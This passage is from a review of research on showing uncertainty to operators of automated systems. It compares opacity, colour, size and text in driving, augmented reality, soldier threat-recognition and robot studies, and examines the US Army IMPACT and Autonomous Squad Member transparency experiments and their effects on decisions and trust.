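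Players did best when they could switch between the displays, which supports MacEachren's 1992 suggestion of separate views for data and uncertainty. Adding numerical probabilities had little effect. When players had the probabilities in either form, they fired at objects further from the city and less likely to be missiles. Firing early protects the city, but firing at objects less likely to be missiles destroys more birds and planes. Whether this was better judgement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

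Comparisons of graphic, verbal and numerical formats in other decision tasks have also found few differences in performance. Whatever the format, people performed better when the display distinguished more finely between probabilities. This is a reason to use more than two or three levels of opacity for forecasts, provided that people can tell the levels apart.

Marks added beside an icon can help too. Cha and colleagues describe a prototype by Riveiro and colleagues for identifying airborne threats, in which the thickness of a yellow line showed how uncertain the sensor readings were. People who had these marks needed significantly fewer attempts to reach a final identification than people who didn't.

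### What looks urgent in an automated car

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, tested 11 visual variables by overlaying them on a picture of the road, as a windscreen display could. One overlay showed the car's uncertainty about steering, and a set of bars showed its uncertainty about braking and accelerating. Both indicated how reliable the automation was at that moment, and therefore how likely the driver was to have to take over, but neither forecast a particular event.

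The 46 participants, 23 for each overlay, sorted three pictures for every variable. People in pilot studies had struggled with the ideas of system uncertainty and reliability, so the researchers asked participants to sort the pictures by urgency instead. Each answer's score was the fraction of its three pairs of pictures (low and medium, medium and high, low and high) that were in the expected order. For example, the order low, high, medium has two of the three pairs in the expected order and scored 0.67. An average of 1 means that everyone agreed on the order, and 0.5 means that people had no shared idea of which end was urgent.

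The table sets the scores for seven of the variables beside the 2012 ratings. Scores are for whichever direction more people chose.

| Variable | 2012 rating | Steering | Braking | Direction compared with 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | Below 4 | 0.96 | 0.99 | No accepted order in 2012 |
| Saturation | Below 4 | 0.96 | 0.93 | Reversed: more vivid is more urgent |
| Opacity | 4 to 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | Unchanged |
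| Colour value | Above 5 | 0.88 | 0.94 | Reversed: darker is more urgent |
| Size | 4 to 5 | 0.75 | 0.91 | Reversed: larger is more urgent |
| Fuzziness | Above 5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | Reversed: sharper is more urgent |
| Position | Above 5 | 0.57 | 0.83 | Drawn too differently to compare |

These results contradict the 2012 ranking. Hue and saturation, which the earlier raters found unacceptable, came out near the top, and fuzziness, their favourite, did poorly. For braking, fuzziness scored only about one standard error above 0.5, so people may have had no shared view of it. The result for position is weak evidence about distance from centre, because the researchers varied lane width and bar height.

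Kunze and colleagues explain the reversals by the different ways map readers and drivers should respond to uncertainty. Doubtful data on a map deserve less weight, so it makes sense to draw them small, pale or blurred. When a car's steering is uncertain, the driver should be more attentive, and large, dark, vivid, sharp overlays attract attention. This would also explain why opacity did not reverse, since the 2012 raters had accepted a more solid symbol as less certain, and a solid overlay also stands out more. At the coastal base, it makes sense to play down a doubtful arrival time but to make an unidentified boat stand out.

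Hue probably succeeded because of colour conventions. The sequence ran from blue through purple to red, and red is a familiar warning. Kunze and colleagues note that the 2012 set (olive, green and purple) had no familiar order, so a designer who picked three arbitrary hues could still expect the 2012 result.

Participants also preferred hue. When they rated how well each variable suited the display, from 0 to 100, hue scored 83 for steering and 79 for braking. Opacity came second for steering with 68 and scored 59 for braking, about the same as flashing. But participants rated each set in the order they had just chosen themselves, so people who disagreed about whether the solid overlay was the most or least urgent could all rate opacity highly. A manufacturer would have to pick one direction, and some of those participants would then misread it.

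Participants ordered hue and the animated variables by urgency, but Kunze writes in a doctoral thesis that includes the study that they ordered them consistently "from low to high uncertainty". The experiment did not test whether drivers would take a red overlay to mean that the car was unsure rather than that there was a hazard ahead. Participants also saw all three levels side by side on a desktop monitor, whereas a driver would see only one at a time, over a moving road.

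### Predicted paths of other vehicles

Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, tested displays in which lines on the road showed the automated car's planned path and the predicted paths of other vehicles. The far end of each line was less certain, because more can change in three seconds than in one.

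The researchers considered the variables from the 2012 study and rejected several of the best. They ruled out location because a path has to stay where the vehicle is going. They left out fuzziness because passengers might blame a blurred line on immature technology, and size because it cluttered scenes with many vehicles. That left shape, hue and opacity. The shape was a single line, a double line marking the vehicle's edges, or a cone that widened with distance. Each shape was shown plain, running from blue (certain) to red (uncertain), fading with distance, or with both effects. This made 12 displays, and a thirteenth video showed no paths.

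In the first study, 280 people in the United States each watched one two-minute video of a simulated city ride and then rated it. None of the 12 displays differed significantly from showing no paths in trust, perceived safety, mental workload or any other measure. With only about 21 people per video, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between any two videos.

Opacity did worse when all the fading displays were compared with all the others, which gave a larger sample. People found the car's behaviour harder to understand when the paths faded (p = 0.006), except when the path was a coloured double line. On a second scale, understanding averaged 13.05 with fading and 13.87 without it (p = 0.042). The far end of a faded path disappears, so viewers may have seen a short forecast when the designers meant a long, uncertain one.

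Colley and colleagues conclude in their abstract that colour conveyed uncertainty best, but in the body of the paper they write that there was "no clear best visualization". Colour had no significant effect on any measure by itself, only in combination with opacity or shape. For example, people found the scene less demanding with colour than without it, but only when the paths did not fade (p = 0.043).

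Even these combined effects are uncertain. A three-factor analysis involves seven tests on each measure: one for each factor, one for each pair of factors and one for all three together. With about ten measures, that makes some 70 tests, of which three or four would be significant by chance. The study found eight significant results. Its evidence against fading is stronger than its evidence for colour.

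Colley and colleagues chose coloured lines for their second study partly because Kunze and colleagues had favoured hue, so the two projects are not independent evidence for hue. They also cite Kunze and colleagues' study as agreeing that opacity is unsuitable, although opacity scored well there in both sorting and preference.

The first study had a more basic problem as a test of uncertainty, because the simulated car's predictions were always right and a red line end never warned of an actual error. Participants also never had to judge how certain a prediction was, so the researchers could learn how they felt about the display but not whether they read it correctly.

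The second study used footage of a real drive lasting nearly seven minutes and a prediction program that could be wrong. The program predicted six possible paths for each vehicle over the next three seconds. To avoid clutter, the display drew only the most probable path, coloured from blue to red. If the program gave a car a 40 per cent chance of turning left and a 35 per cent chance of going straight on, viewers would see only the left turn, and the colour along that line wouldn't show them that the car might well go straight.

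The 238 participants in this study saw the car's own planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both or neither. Average trust was 3.71 out of 5 with the planned path and 3.41 without it (p = 0.004). Every path was coloured, so this comparison measures the effect of showing the path but doesn't measure the effect of showing its uncertainty. One participant said, perhaps reasonably, that the colours raised doubts about whether the car could drive itself.

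Showing the predicted paths as lines on the road raised ratings of the car's steering from 5.51 to 5.93 out of 7, and of its braking and acceleration from 5.24 to 5.67. Everyone watched the same drive, in which a member of the team drove the car by hand, so the lines could not have changed the driving. The prediction method had a miss rate of 0.63 on a large standard set of recorded traffic. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that a test of calibrated trust would have to compare systems of different ability.

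### Small pointers in augmented reality

When someone wearing smart glasses asks "What does that sign say?", the software may be unable to determine which of several signs they mean. In *Uncertain Pointer*, Tsai, Tacconi and colleagues (2026) tested ways to mark the candidates and show how likely each was to be the one meant. The system here is classifying something in the present rather than forecasting, and the wearer already knows the right answer.

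The researchers first had 60 people compare markers that didn't show confidence, and dropped the weakest designs, including those that filled the whole object with colour. A second group of 40 people then watched videos of four scenes (a tower, tennis courts, paintings and books), each with three to five marked objects. The markers showed the software's confidence through colour, opacity, size or a written percentage. Larger or more opaque markers meant higher confidence. Participants counted the marked objects, then clicked on the ones with the highest and lowest confidence. Unlike the driving studies, this one therefore measured whether people read the symbols correctly.

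People made more mistakes with opacity than with colour, size or text, both in counting the objects and in finding the least certain one. They also found opacity the least intuitive and most effortful, and liked it least. Text percentages produced the fewest errors, followed by size. For finding the least certain object, the gap between opacity and text was 1.87 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind, and the gap between opacity and size was 1.17.

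The four methods did not differ significantly when people looked for the *most* certain object. Opacity caused trouble at the faint end of the scale. People seem to have overlooked the marker altogether there, because difficulty ranking the levels should not by itself have made counting hard.

Opacity did best on one measure, how well people could see the object behind the marker. Size and text came last on this measure. Some participants who found percentages easy to read also found them distracting. The choice between opacity and size therefore depends on whether the user needs to study the object or the software's confidence in it. A vehicle icon on a map may have little behind it worth seeing, which favours size.

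This ranking seems to contradict the finding of Kunze and colleagues, whose participants preferred opacity to size. Tsai and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to scale. The driving overlays covered broad stretches of road, and differences in opacity are easier to see over a large area than on a small marker. An aircraft icon is closer in size to the marker than to the overlays.

The tasks differed as well. In the driving study, people compared three copies of the same scene, so every overlay had the same background. In the augmented reality videos, participants compared markers on different objects, so two equally opaque markers could look unequal. The studies also measured different things. People can agree on which end of a scale is urgent when they see the whole scale, but still miss the faint end in a busy scene.

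Outlines had a similar problem. They were the favourite for marking a single object in the first experiment, but did badly at showing levels of confidence. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a thin line has too little area for people to see changes in its strength. This is another reason to fade only the inside of an icon.

The researchers tried to space the levels fairly by using power laws for apparent strength, like the one for area. For opacity they used an exponent of 1.7, which implies that a marker at half the opacity looks only about 31 per cent as strong. Spacing the levels differently might narrow the gap between the methods. Outdoor light would probably widen it, because glare weakens colour and opacity more than size or text.

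Tsai and colleagues deliberately left out blur, the highest-rated variable of 2012. If the software blurred the less likely objects and the wearer wanted one of them, the display would hide it. Blur was also left out of the predicted paths, so it has had little testing on automated systems. Its one direct test, the urgency sort, went badly.

### Threat estimates for soldiers

Some researchers have concluded that the 2012 variables are unsuitable for urgent decisions. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, worked on displays that draw a box around a possible target. They cite the 2012 ranking but chose not to fade or blur the box, because soldiers might then not see it. Instead, they put a separate gauge above the box.

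The gauge came in two versions, a bar and a row of ten dots. An empty gauge meant that the software classified the target as a friend with certainty, a full one meant an enemy with certainty, and a half-full one meant that the software could not classify the target. The gauge combined the classification with its uncertainty, like the faint missile in the missile defence game. The software updated the gauge ten times a second, and its estimate became more accurate as the target approached.

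Thirty-six soldiers took part in a virtual reality test, and the analysis included 29 of them. In each trial, a figure walked towards them from 50 or 75 metres away, wearing camouflage that mixed friendly and enemy patterns in different proportions. The soldiers had to decide which side the figure was on while also watching nearby windows for a civilian. They did this with the box alone, with the bar and with the dots.

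Neither gauge clearly changed the overall error rate. Soldiers were wrong 40 per cent of the time when the figure started far away and 30 per cent when it started near. They were wrong 48 per cent of the time with the most ambiguous camouflage. The researchers had predicted that the gauges would improve accuracy and that dots would work best.

The gauges may have changed which mistakes people made. The table covers figures that started at 75 metres in wholly friendly or wholly enemy camouflage.

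| Display | Wrong when the soldier answered "enemy" | Wrong when the soldier answered "friend" |
|---|---|---|
| Box alone | 18% | 38% |
| Bar | 39% | 39% |
| Dots | 33% | 37% |

With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about calling anyone an enemy and were usually right when they did. This caution disappeared when the display included a gauge. Gardony and colleagues interpret the change as greater trust in the software when targets are hard to see, and attribute the original caution to training against friendly fire.

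The same figures could also be read less favourably, because the two kinds of answer became equal when "enemy" answers got worse, while "friend" answers hardly changed. A wrong "enemy" answer means firing on a friend. The software's estimate was also least accurate at long range, where soldiers appear to have relied on it most.

The evidence for either reading is thin. The plausible range for wrong "enemy" answers was 6 to 34 per cent with the box and 20 to 47 per cent with the dots, so the two overlap a good deal. The published comparisons are between the two answers within each display, not between displays. The range printed for the bar does not contain the estimate of 39 per cent, so there must be a misprint. The researchers also inferred trust from the pattern of mistakes and did not measure it directly.

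### A robot that hesitates

A robot can show uncertainty without using a symbol. In *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making* (Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues, 2024), 36 people packed pill boxes alongside a robot arm. They were asked to imagine that, after a factory accident, some of the robot's boxes might contain defective pills. The robot assessed each box, showed its confidence that the pills were sound and packed it. The participant then decided whether to ship the package or send it for testing. The robot was classifying what was already in the box, although its assessment was also relevant to what would happen to a patient.

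For half of the participants, a phone on the arm showed a grid of 100 small pill boxes, with the number of white ones equal to the robot's percentage confidence. For the other half, the robot hesitated. It hovered over the box for up to six seconds and then carried it more slowly. With *c* as its confidence from 0 to 1, the total time in seconds was

time = 6(1 − *c*) + 5 + 5(1 − *c*) = 5 + 11(1 − *c*)

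The robot took just over 14 seconds at a confidence of 0.16, about 5.6 seconds at 0.95 and 5 seconds at full confidence. Low confidence is therefore obvious from the robot's timing, but at 0.95 the robot is only about 0.6 seconds slower than at full confidence. The grid at 95 per cent has five dark boxes, which people can see and count.

This arithmetic fits the results of a preliminary test in which 60 online raters watched videos and said whether the robot's confidence was low, high or complete. When confidence was low, at least 90 per cent of answers were right for hesitation and at least 80 per cent for the grid. When it was high or complete, 40 to 60 per cent were right for hesitation and 70 to 80 per cent for the grid. Each figure comes from about ten people, so only the general pattern is reliable.

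In the main experiment, participants who watched the robot hesitate shipped an average of 7.0 packages out of ten, compared with 4.7 for those who saw the grid. The researchers counted shipping as correct only at 100 per cent confidence, because defective pills could harm someone. When the robot was fully confident, 12 of 18 people in the hesitation group correctly shipped all ten packages, compared with 7 of 18 in the grid group. Six people in the grid group changed their minds during that round, while nobody in the hesitation group did.

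When the robot was mostly 90 to 99 per cent confident, the rule required people to ship nothing. Across both groups, they shipped about seven packages in ten, not significantly fewer than when the robot was fully confident. People may have missed the slight uncertainty, or noticed it and thought it acceptable, but under the rule both are the same mistake. Payments like those in the power-cut experiment would have distinguished between these two explanations.

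After each round the researchers asked for the robot's average confidence, but the question used the word "uncertainty". In the fully confident round, the grid group's answers averaged 76 per cent, with a standard deviation of 35. Some participants may have read the grid correctly and answered zero, because a fully confident robot has no uncertainty.

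## Army experiments with faded icons and operators' decisions

US Army researchers studied decisions more like the one at the coastal base in two projects whose displays used opacity to mark doubtful projections. The Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (IMPACT) helps one operator direct a team of unmanned vehicles that defends a base. The Autonomous Squad Member (ASM) is a small robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Only IMPACT tested whether people accepted the agent's plan when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong. University students took part in these experiments, and Cha and colleagues explain that the researchers simplified the displays for people without military experience.

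### The vehicle-planning display

Students in the IMPACT experiments supervised six simulated vehicles: two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats. Before each mission they received four intelligence messages, two of them relevant. The agent then recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a fallback. In three of every eight missions, Plan B was the better choice because of information the agent did not have, such as a new weather report or a change in the commander's intentions.

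The students therefore couldn't pick out the bad plans from the agent's symbols alone. A sign that an aircraft's speed was uncertain might prompt a student to look for a message about the wind, but the student still had to connect the two.

Mercado and colleagues' display marked uncertainty in three places. It made the vehicle's icon on the map translucent, along with a wedge of a pie chart that showed how much weight the agent gave to speed, sensor coverage and the vehicle's capabilities. A line of text also stated what was uncertain, such as the effect of fog on speed. After the experiment, the researchers noted that participants had made little use of the map, so the translucent vehicles probably had little influence. Participants also had to compare the plans one feature at a time, because the display put one plan's pie chart above the other's.

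For the next experiment, the researchers redesigned the display and added more information to the maps. Each of its three parts marked uncertainty in its own way.

| Part of the display | What it showed | Sign of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A map for each plan | Vehicles, drawn larger if they were faster, each with a small icon for the time to its target | A less opaque vehicle |
| Comparison of the plans | A circle for each plan on four scales: time, coverage, fuel and capability | A hollow circle instead of a filled one |
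| Text | The agent's reasons and predictions | Yellow statements of what the agent did not know and what it had assumed |

A higher circle meant the plan did better on that scale. The scales ran from most important on the left to least important on the right. The designers put the yellow text level with the hollow circle so people could move easily from the symbol to its explanation. In one example, the text stated that the length of a search was uncertain and that the agent had assumed a short one.

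Icon size showed speed, so a fast aircraft with an uncertain arrival time had a large, faint icon. In Kilgore and Voshell's display, the same icon would have meant a vehicle that would arrive soon but had unsuitable sensors. The faded vehicles and hollow circles showed that a forecast was uncertain but not how uncertain, so the experiment could not test whether people can read degrees of uncertainty from opacity.

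### Accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones

Mercado and colleagues compared three displays. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added projections and their uncertainty. The table's figures come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department. The table's last column combines proper use and correct rejection, weighted five-eighths and three-eighths to match how often the agent was right and wrong.

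| Display | Proper use | Correct rejection | All correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasoning, projections and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who accepted Plan A every time would have made the right choice in 62.5 per cent of missions. Participants did only about 6 percentage points better than that with the basic plan, so their own judgement added little, but they did more than 23 points better with the fullest display.

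Reasoning raised proper use by 11 points and correct rejection by 12. Adding projections and uncertainty raised correct rejection by a further 14 points, which was significant, and proper use by 2, which was not. This addition helped people catch about one more bad plan in every 19 missions. Proper use would have fallen if the signs of uncertainty had merely made people more suspicious, because they would also have overridden more of the good plans.

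The Army's summaries differ on what this last step added. Cha and colleagues write that it had a minimal effect on performance compared with adding reasoning alone. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that performance was highest, and trust best calibrated, with the fullest display. Bhaskara's figures suggest a reason for the difference. Proper use hardly changed, which fits Cha and colleagues' account, but there was a large gain in correct rejection, which their account leaves out. A designer who relied on it might drop the information that helped people most when the agent was wrong.

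Bhaskara attributes the gain to uncertainty, saying in the review that it led people to question the agent's recommendation. But the fullest display was at level 3 of the SAT model, which includes projections as well as their uncertainty. People might have rejected more bad plans because they could see the predicted outcomes, which of those outcomes were doubtful, or both.

### Adding uncertainty separately

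Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, tested three versions of the redesigned display with students. The simplest version showed the plan and the agent's reasoning, another added projections, and the fullest also added uncertainty. The agent was again right in five of every eight missions.

Performance and trust calibration were better with the displays that gave more information. Students' rates of proper use and correct rejection were highest with the fullest display, and both were significantly higher than with reasoning alone. But all the significant differences that Stowers and colleagues reported involved the reasoning-only version. They reported none between projections with and without uncertainty, so the results do not establish that marking uncertainty helped.

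Cha and colleagues call the improvement with uncertainty the main finding of the experiment. This fairly describes how the fullest display compared with the simplest one, but projections alone might account for much of the improvement.

Showing uncertainty may still have had a benefit that the experiment could not detect, especially in helping students correctly reject bad plans, since they saw a bad plan in only three missions out of eight.

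The abstract of the 2020 article lists different versions: basic information, then reasoning, then reasoning with uncertainty. It doesn't mention a version with projections alone, though Cha and colleagues, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, and Bhaskara's review of an earlier report on the experiment all describe one.

### Time, effort and trust in the vehicle-planning experiments

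Better decisions could require more work or time. Neither IMPACT experiment found a significant increase in workload, which the researchers measured by asking people how demanding the task felt. The other results were less consistent.

| Measure | Mercado and colleagues | Stowers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | No significant difference | Longer with the fullest display than with reasoning alone |
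| Usability | Lowest with the basic plan; no difference between the other two | Highest with projections; lowest once uncertainty was present |
| Trust in the agent's analysis of information | No significant difference | Highest with uncertainty |
| Trust in the agent's suggestions | Higher with the fullest display than with the basic plan | Highest with projections; lower with uncertainty |

Stowers and colleagues attribute the slower responses to the extra time people needed to process the information. They consider the delay a small drawback, and it probably would be when an operator has minutes to compare plans. When an operator is responding to an incoming missile, the same delay could cancel the benefit of a better decision.

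The usability questionnaire included questions such as whether people would like to use the system often. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an earlier evaluation of the redesigned interface, found that usability seemed to fall when the display showed uncertainty, even as performance and reliance on key parts of the interface rose. Bhaskara notes that this early report gave no significance tests. In the later analysis, usability differed significantly across the three versions, and a designer choosing by these ratings would have picked the one that showed projections without uncertainty.

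The trust questionnaire measured trust in the agent's ability to analyse information separately from trust in its ability to suggest decisions. In the later experiment, displaying uncertainty was associated with higher trust in the analysis but not in the suggestions. This combination is plausible, because a student who reads that the agent has no information about the wind may think its analysis is more thorough but be less inclined to accept a plan that depends on the wind.

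Mercado and colleagues expected no difference in trust in the agent's analysis, because the information in the display was always accurate even when the recommendation was wrong. They used only the trust ratings that people gave after their first block of missions, while Stowers and colleagues tracked trust over the experiment and adjusted for people's existing attitudes to automation. The questionnaires were similar, but these differences make it risky to attribute a change in trust between the two experiments to the new display.

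### The squad robot's display

The ASM robot travels with soldiers who may come under fire at any moment, so its designers wanted a display that people could take in at a glance. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested an early version in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*. Green, yellow or red icons showed the condition of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications. On the map, red rings surrounded areas with hazards for the robot, such as rough ground or jammed signals, and green rings surrounded areas with helpful conditions, such as smooth terrain.

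The fullest version added a second set of icons for the robot's predicted condition at the end of the route. It also used a semi-opaque ring to mean that the robot was uncertain about conditions in that area, and a semi-opaque background behind a predicted resource to mean that the loss might be smaller than shown or might not happen.

The designers later replaced the coloured backgrounds with red squares next to an icon for the resource. One square meant a low loss, two a moderate loss and three a severe loss. Solid squares showed losses that the robot predicted with certainty, and semi-opaque squares showed further losses that were possible. If *s* is the number of solid squares and *t* the number of semi-opaque ones, then

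*s* ≤ predicted loss ≤ *s* + *t*

For example, one solid and one semi-opaque square beside a battery meant that the robot would lose one level of energy and might lose a second. This is more informative than a faded vehicle because it shows both the smallest and the largest predicted loss, though not how likely the larger loss is.

The map showed a small solid area around a hazard if its position was certain, and a larger semi-opaque area if it was uncertain. Larger symbols also meant less certainty in the symbol set by Brus and colleagues. Because size and opacity changed together, a viewer could recognise an uncertain hazard from the size of the area alone.

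### The first test of the squad robot

Boyce and colleagues divided 45 students into three groups of 15. One group saw only the robot's current condition, another also saw the rings that showed why its condition changed, and the third saw all of this plus projections and uncertainty. The students answered questions while watching the robot complete six routes, such as which resources were green and how many hazard areas were visible. They did not control the robot or decide whether to follow its advice.

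Showing projections and uncertainty did not clearly improve situation awareness. The groups with and without them were almost equally accurate about the number of visible hazards (89 and 88 per cent) and the type of hazard the robot had last passed through (81 and 79 per cent). When asked why a resource had fallen, the group with them did slightly worse (79 per cent, compared with 86). A combined test of six questions found no evidence of a difference between the groups (p = 0.978).

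The fullest display had little chance to help, though, because most of the questions were about the present or the recent past. Only one, about which resource the robot should worry about least, was arguably about the future, and none was about what the robot was uncertain of. A participant could therefore have understood every semi-opaque ring without scoring any better.

The trust results are easy to overstate. Students completed an 11-item questionnaire before and after watching the robot, with higher scores indicating more trust.

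| Information shown | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Current condition | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| Condition and reasons | 57.2 | 60.7 |
| Condition, reasons, projections and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 |

Changes in trust over time differed significantly across the groups (p = 0.045), and only the group that saw reasons became more trusting. Cha and colleagues summarise this as higher trust in that group than in the other two. But its final average was only 0.6 points above that of the group with the fullest display, which had started with the highest trust. No pair of groups differed significantly in follow-up tests, and changes on another trust questionnaire did not differ significantly across the groups (p = 0.677).

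Boyce and colleagues asked the students which parts of the interface they had used or found useful. In the group with the fullest display, twelve named the icons for the robot's current condition, and none named the uncertainty rings or the predicted condition. This suggests that many students ignored the added symbols and relied on the simplest part of the display, although people do not always notice what has influenced them. Boyce and colleagues thought the experiment was better treated as a pilot because the groups were so small.

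### Projections helped, but uncertainty added no further gain

The next experiment tested projections and uncertainty separately with the redesigned ASM display. The results appeared in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) and *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017). Sixty participants used four versions of the display in different orders. The first version showed the robot's current state and goal, the second added its main reason for acting, the third added its projections, and the fourth added its uncertainty.

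Participants monitored the robot while looking for threats in a virtual environment. When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and the researchers asked participants about the robot's current state, the reasons for its action and what would happen next. These questions were a fairer test of projections than the questions in the earlier experiment.

Participants understood the robot's reasons better with projections than with reasons alone. With projections, they also predicted its future state better than with either of the two simpler displays, and they trusted it more. The effects were modest. The display accounted for roughly 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in situation awareness and 10 per cent in trust. Participants' knowledge of the robot's current state did not change significantly, nor did workload or perceived usability.

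Adding uncertainty did not further improve situation awareness or trust. The figures do not establish that it cancelled the gains from the other information, although Cha and colleagues write that it seemed to. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that the slight fall in trust when the display added uncertainty was not significant. Scores with the fullest display did not differ significantly from those with projections but no uncertainty, or from those with the simpler displays. Adding uncertainty to projections could have lowered scores somewhat, left them about the same, or even raised them a little if the sample was unrepresentative.

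The questions about outcomes may also have become harder to answer. A participant who saw two solid squares could report a moderate loss, but with one solid and one semi-opaque square, the loss could be low or moderate. A test that accepts only one answer gives no credit for knowing the range, and may even penalise it.

Cha and colleagues suggest that showing uncertainty may have helped people calibrate their trust. That is possible, but participants never had to choose whether to rely on the robot, and the experiment did not compare their trust with how often its forecasts came true. A lower trust rating could mean that people had become more discerning or that they just liked the robot less.

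### Fading arrived with text and new facts

None of these experiments isolates the effect of opacity. To show uncertainty, the IMPACT researchers faded the vehicles, made circles hollow and added yellow text about what the agent did not know. The text alone could have improved decisions. For example, a student might read in the text that the aircraft's speed is uncertain because the agent has no information about the wind, and read in an intelligence message that there is a strong headwind. That student would have a good reason to choose Plan B even if the aircraft on the map were fully opaque.

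Some evidence suggests that the text mattered more than the faded vehicles. Participants in the earlier experiment made little use of the map, where the vehicles appeared. In the later experiment, participants took longer to respond when the display included uncertainty, perhaps because they were reading extra text. Neither observation is conclusive, because participants may have paid more attention to the map after the redesign, and thinking about uncertain forecasts could also take longer.

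Words alone changed people's decisions in an experiment with a different agent, RoboLeader. Bhaskara reports that Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy while RoboLeader recommended route changes. Some participants saw only the recommendation, some also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog, and some saw the reason and the age of the fog report. People who saw the reason accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation, but adding the age of the report removed this advantage.

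The age of a report helps show how uncertain it is, since an hour-old report of fog may no longer be true. But participants had to work out what the age implied, and *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests that this ambiguity may have caused the trouble. The IMPACT text gave more help by stating what was uncertain and what the agent had assumed. Neither RoboLeader's reason nor the age of the report involved a faded symbol, so an improvement after adding uncertainty to a display is weak evidence that fading works.

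Combining the changes could also hide any harm from fading. If the yellow text helped people reject several bad plans while the faint vehicles made them overlook one, overall performance would still improve. Opacity made people miss objects in the augmented reality experiment by Tsai and colleagues, so this is a realistic concern for small icons on a busy map.

Comparing the two IMPACT experiments can't separate the effect of fading the vehicles from the effect of the yellow text, because the researchers changed the layout, the charts and the map between experiments. Keeping the yellow text the same and fading the vehicles in only one version would show whether fading adds anything once people know what is uncertain and why.

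Testing opacity without text would require another control. A faded vehicle among solid ones shows that its forecast is doubtful, so comparing it with a solid vehicle would test the effect of that information as well as the symbol. If the control were a solid vehicle with a question mark beside it, both versions would give the same information, and a difference in people's decisions could reasonably be attributed to the symbol.

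The ASM experiments have a similar problem. The semi-opaque squares added possible losses to the forecast, and the semi-opaque areas on the map were larger as well as fainter, so the researchers could not have credited any improvement to opacity. Participants did no better with them, but this isn't strong evidence against opacity either, because the symbol may have been clear and the information of little use for the task.

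### Why the two displays may have differed

The researchers reported no significant gain from adding uncertainty to projections for either the IMPACT planning task or the squad robot (ASM). The fullest IMPACT display led to better decisions than reasoning alone, while the fullest ASM display did not significantly improve situation awareness or trust over any simpler version. Cha and colleagues conclude that uncertainty was important for IMPACT but less so for ASM, which makes the contrast sound larger than it was.

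In the later IMPACT experiment, trust in the agent's suggestions followed much the same pattern as trust in the squad robot. It was highest when the interface showed projections and lower when it also showed uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) also reports that adding uncertainty to the interface did not further increase operators' trust.

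Cha and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the demands of the missions. Someone planning the defence of a base may have time to compare forecasts and read why one is doubtful, while a soldier under attack needs an immediate answer. They suggest that marking uncertainty may be less useful when time is very short. This is plausible, but the experiments did not vary time pressure, and Bhaskara lists its effect as a question for future research. The students who watched the ASM robot were not under attack, so real soldiers' needs may explain the display's design better than they explain the results.

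Another explanation is that the IMPACT text gave reasons for the uncertainty, such as the unknown condition of a road. Cha and colleagues write that marking outcomes as uncertain was especially useful when the display could state why. An ASM participant who saw a semi-opaque square knew that the robot might use more energy, but not whether the cause was the terrain, the battery or something else. A planner who knows the cause can look for the missing information, but one who sees only a general warning has little to act on.

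Boyce and colleagues suggest that people may have had more information than they wanted. They think students might trust a detailed display more than a very sparse one, but less than one that shows only what they need. That would explain why the students went back to the icons for the robot's current condition. It fits less well with the later ASM experiment, where participants did better after the display added projections and reported no increase in workload.

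The simplest explanation may be that the tasks differed. In IMPACT, a doubtful arrival time could make Plan B the better choice, so students had a reason to notice it. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests that the ASM participants did not need the additional detail for their task. They had to understand what the robot was doing and predict what would happen, but none of their decisions depended on whether a loss of battery power was certain or only possible. If they had been choosing between a direct route and a longer one with a safer energy supply, the semi-opaque square could have changed their choice.

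## Whether uncertainty displays lead operators to trust the right forecasts

An operator who learns that the agent is unsure about the aircraft's arrival time may report less trust in the agent, accept fewer of its plans, or get better at telling its good plans from its bad ones. Only the last is an improvement in judgement. To measure it, researchers have to compare how often operators accept good plans with how often they accept bad ones.

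Trust questionnaires predict behaviour poorly. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation between individuals' trust in automation and their dependence on it. Changes in the automation's reliability also affected trust more than twice as strongly as they affected behaviour. In Pharmer and colleagues' own two experiments, however, students who trusted a ship-steering aid more followed its advice more often, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.67. Squaring these correlations shows that differences in trust accounted for about 20 to 45 per cent of the differences in compliance.

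The source of operators' trust may also matter. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes a study by Hussein and colleagues of people working with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust that came mainly from the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust that came from its transparency increased the number of correct rejections.

### Sensitivity and bias

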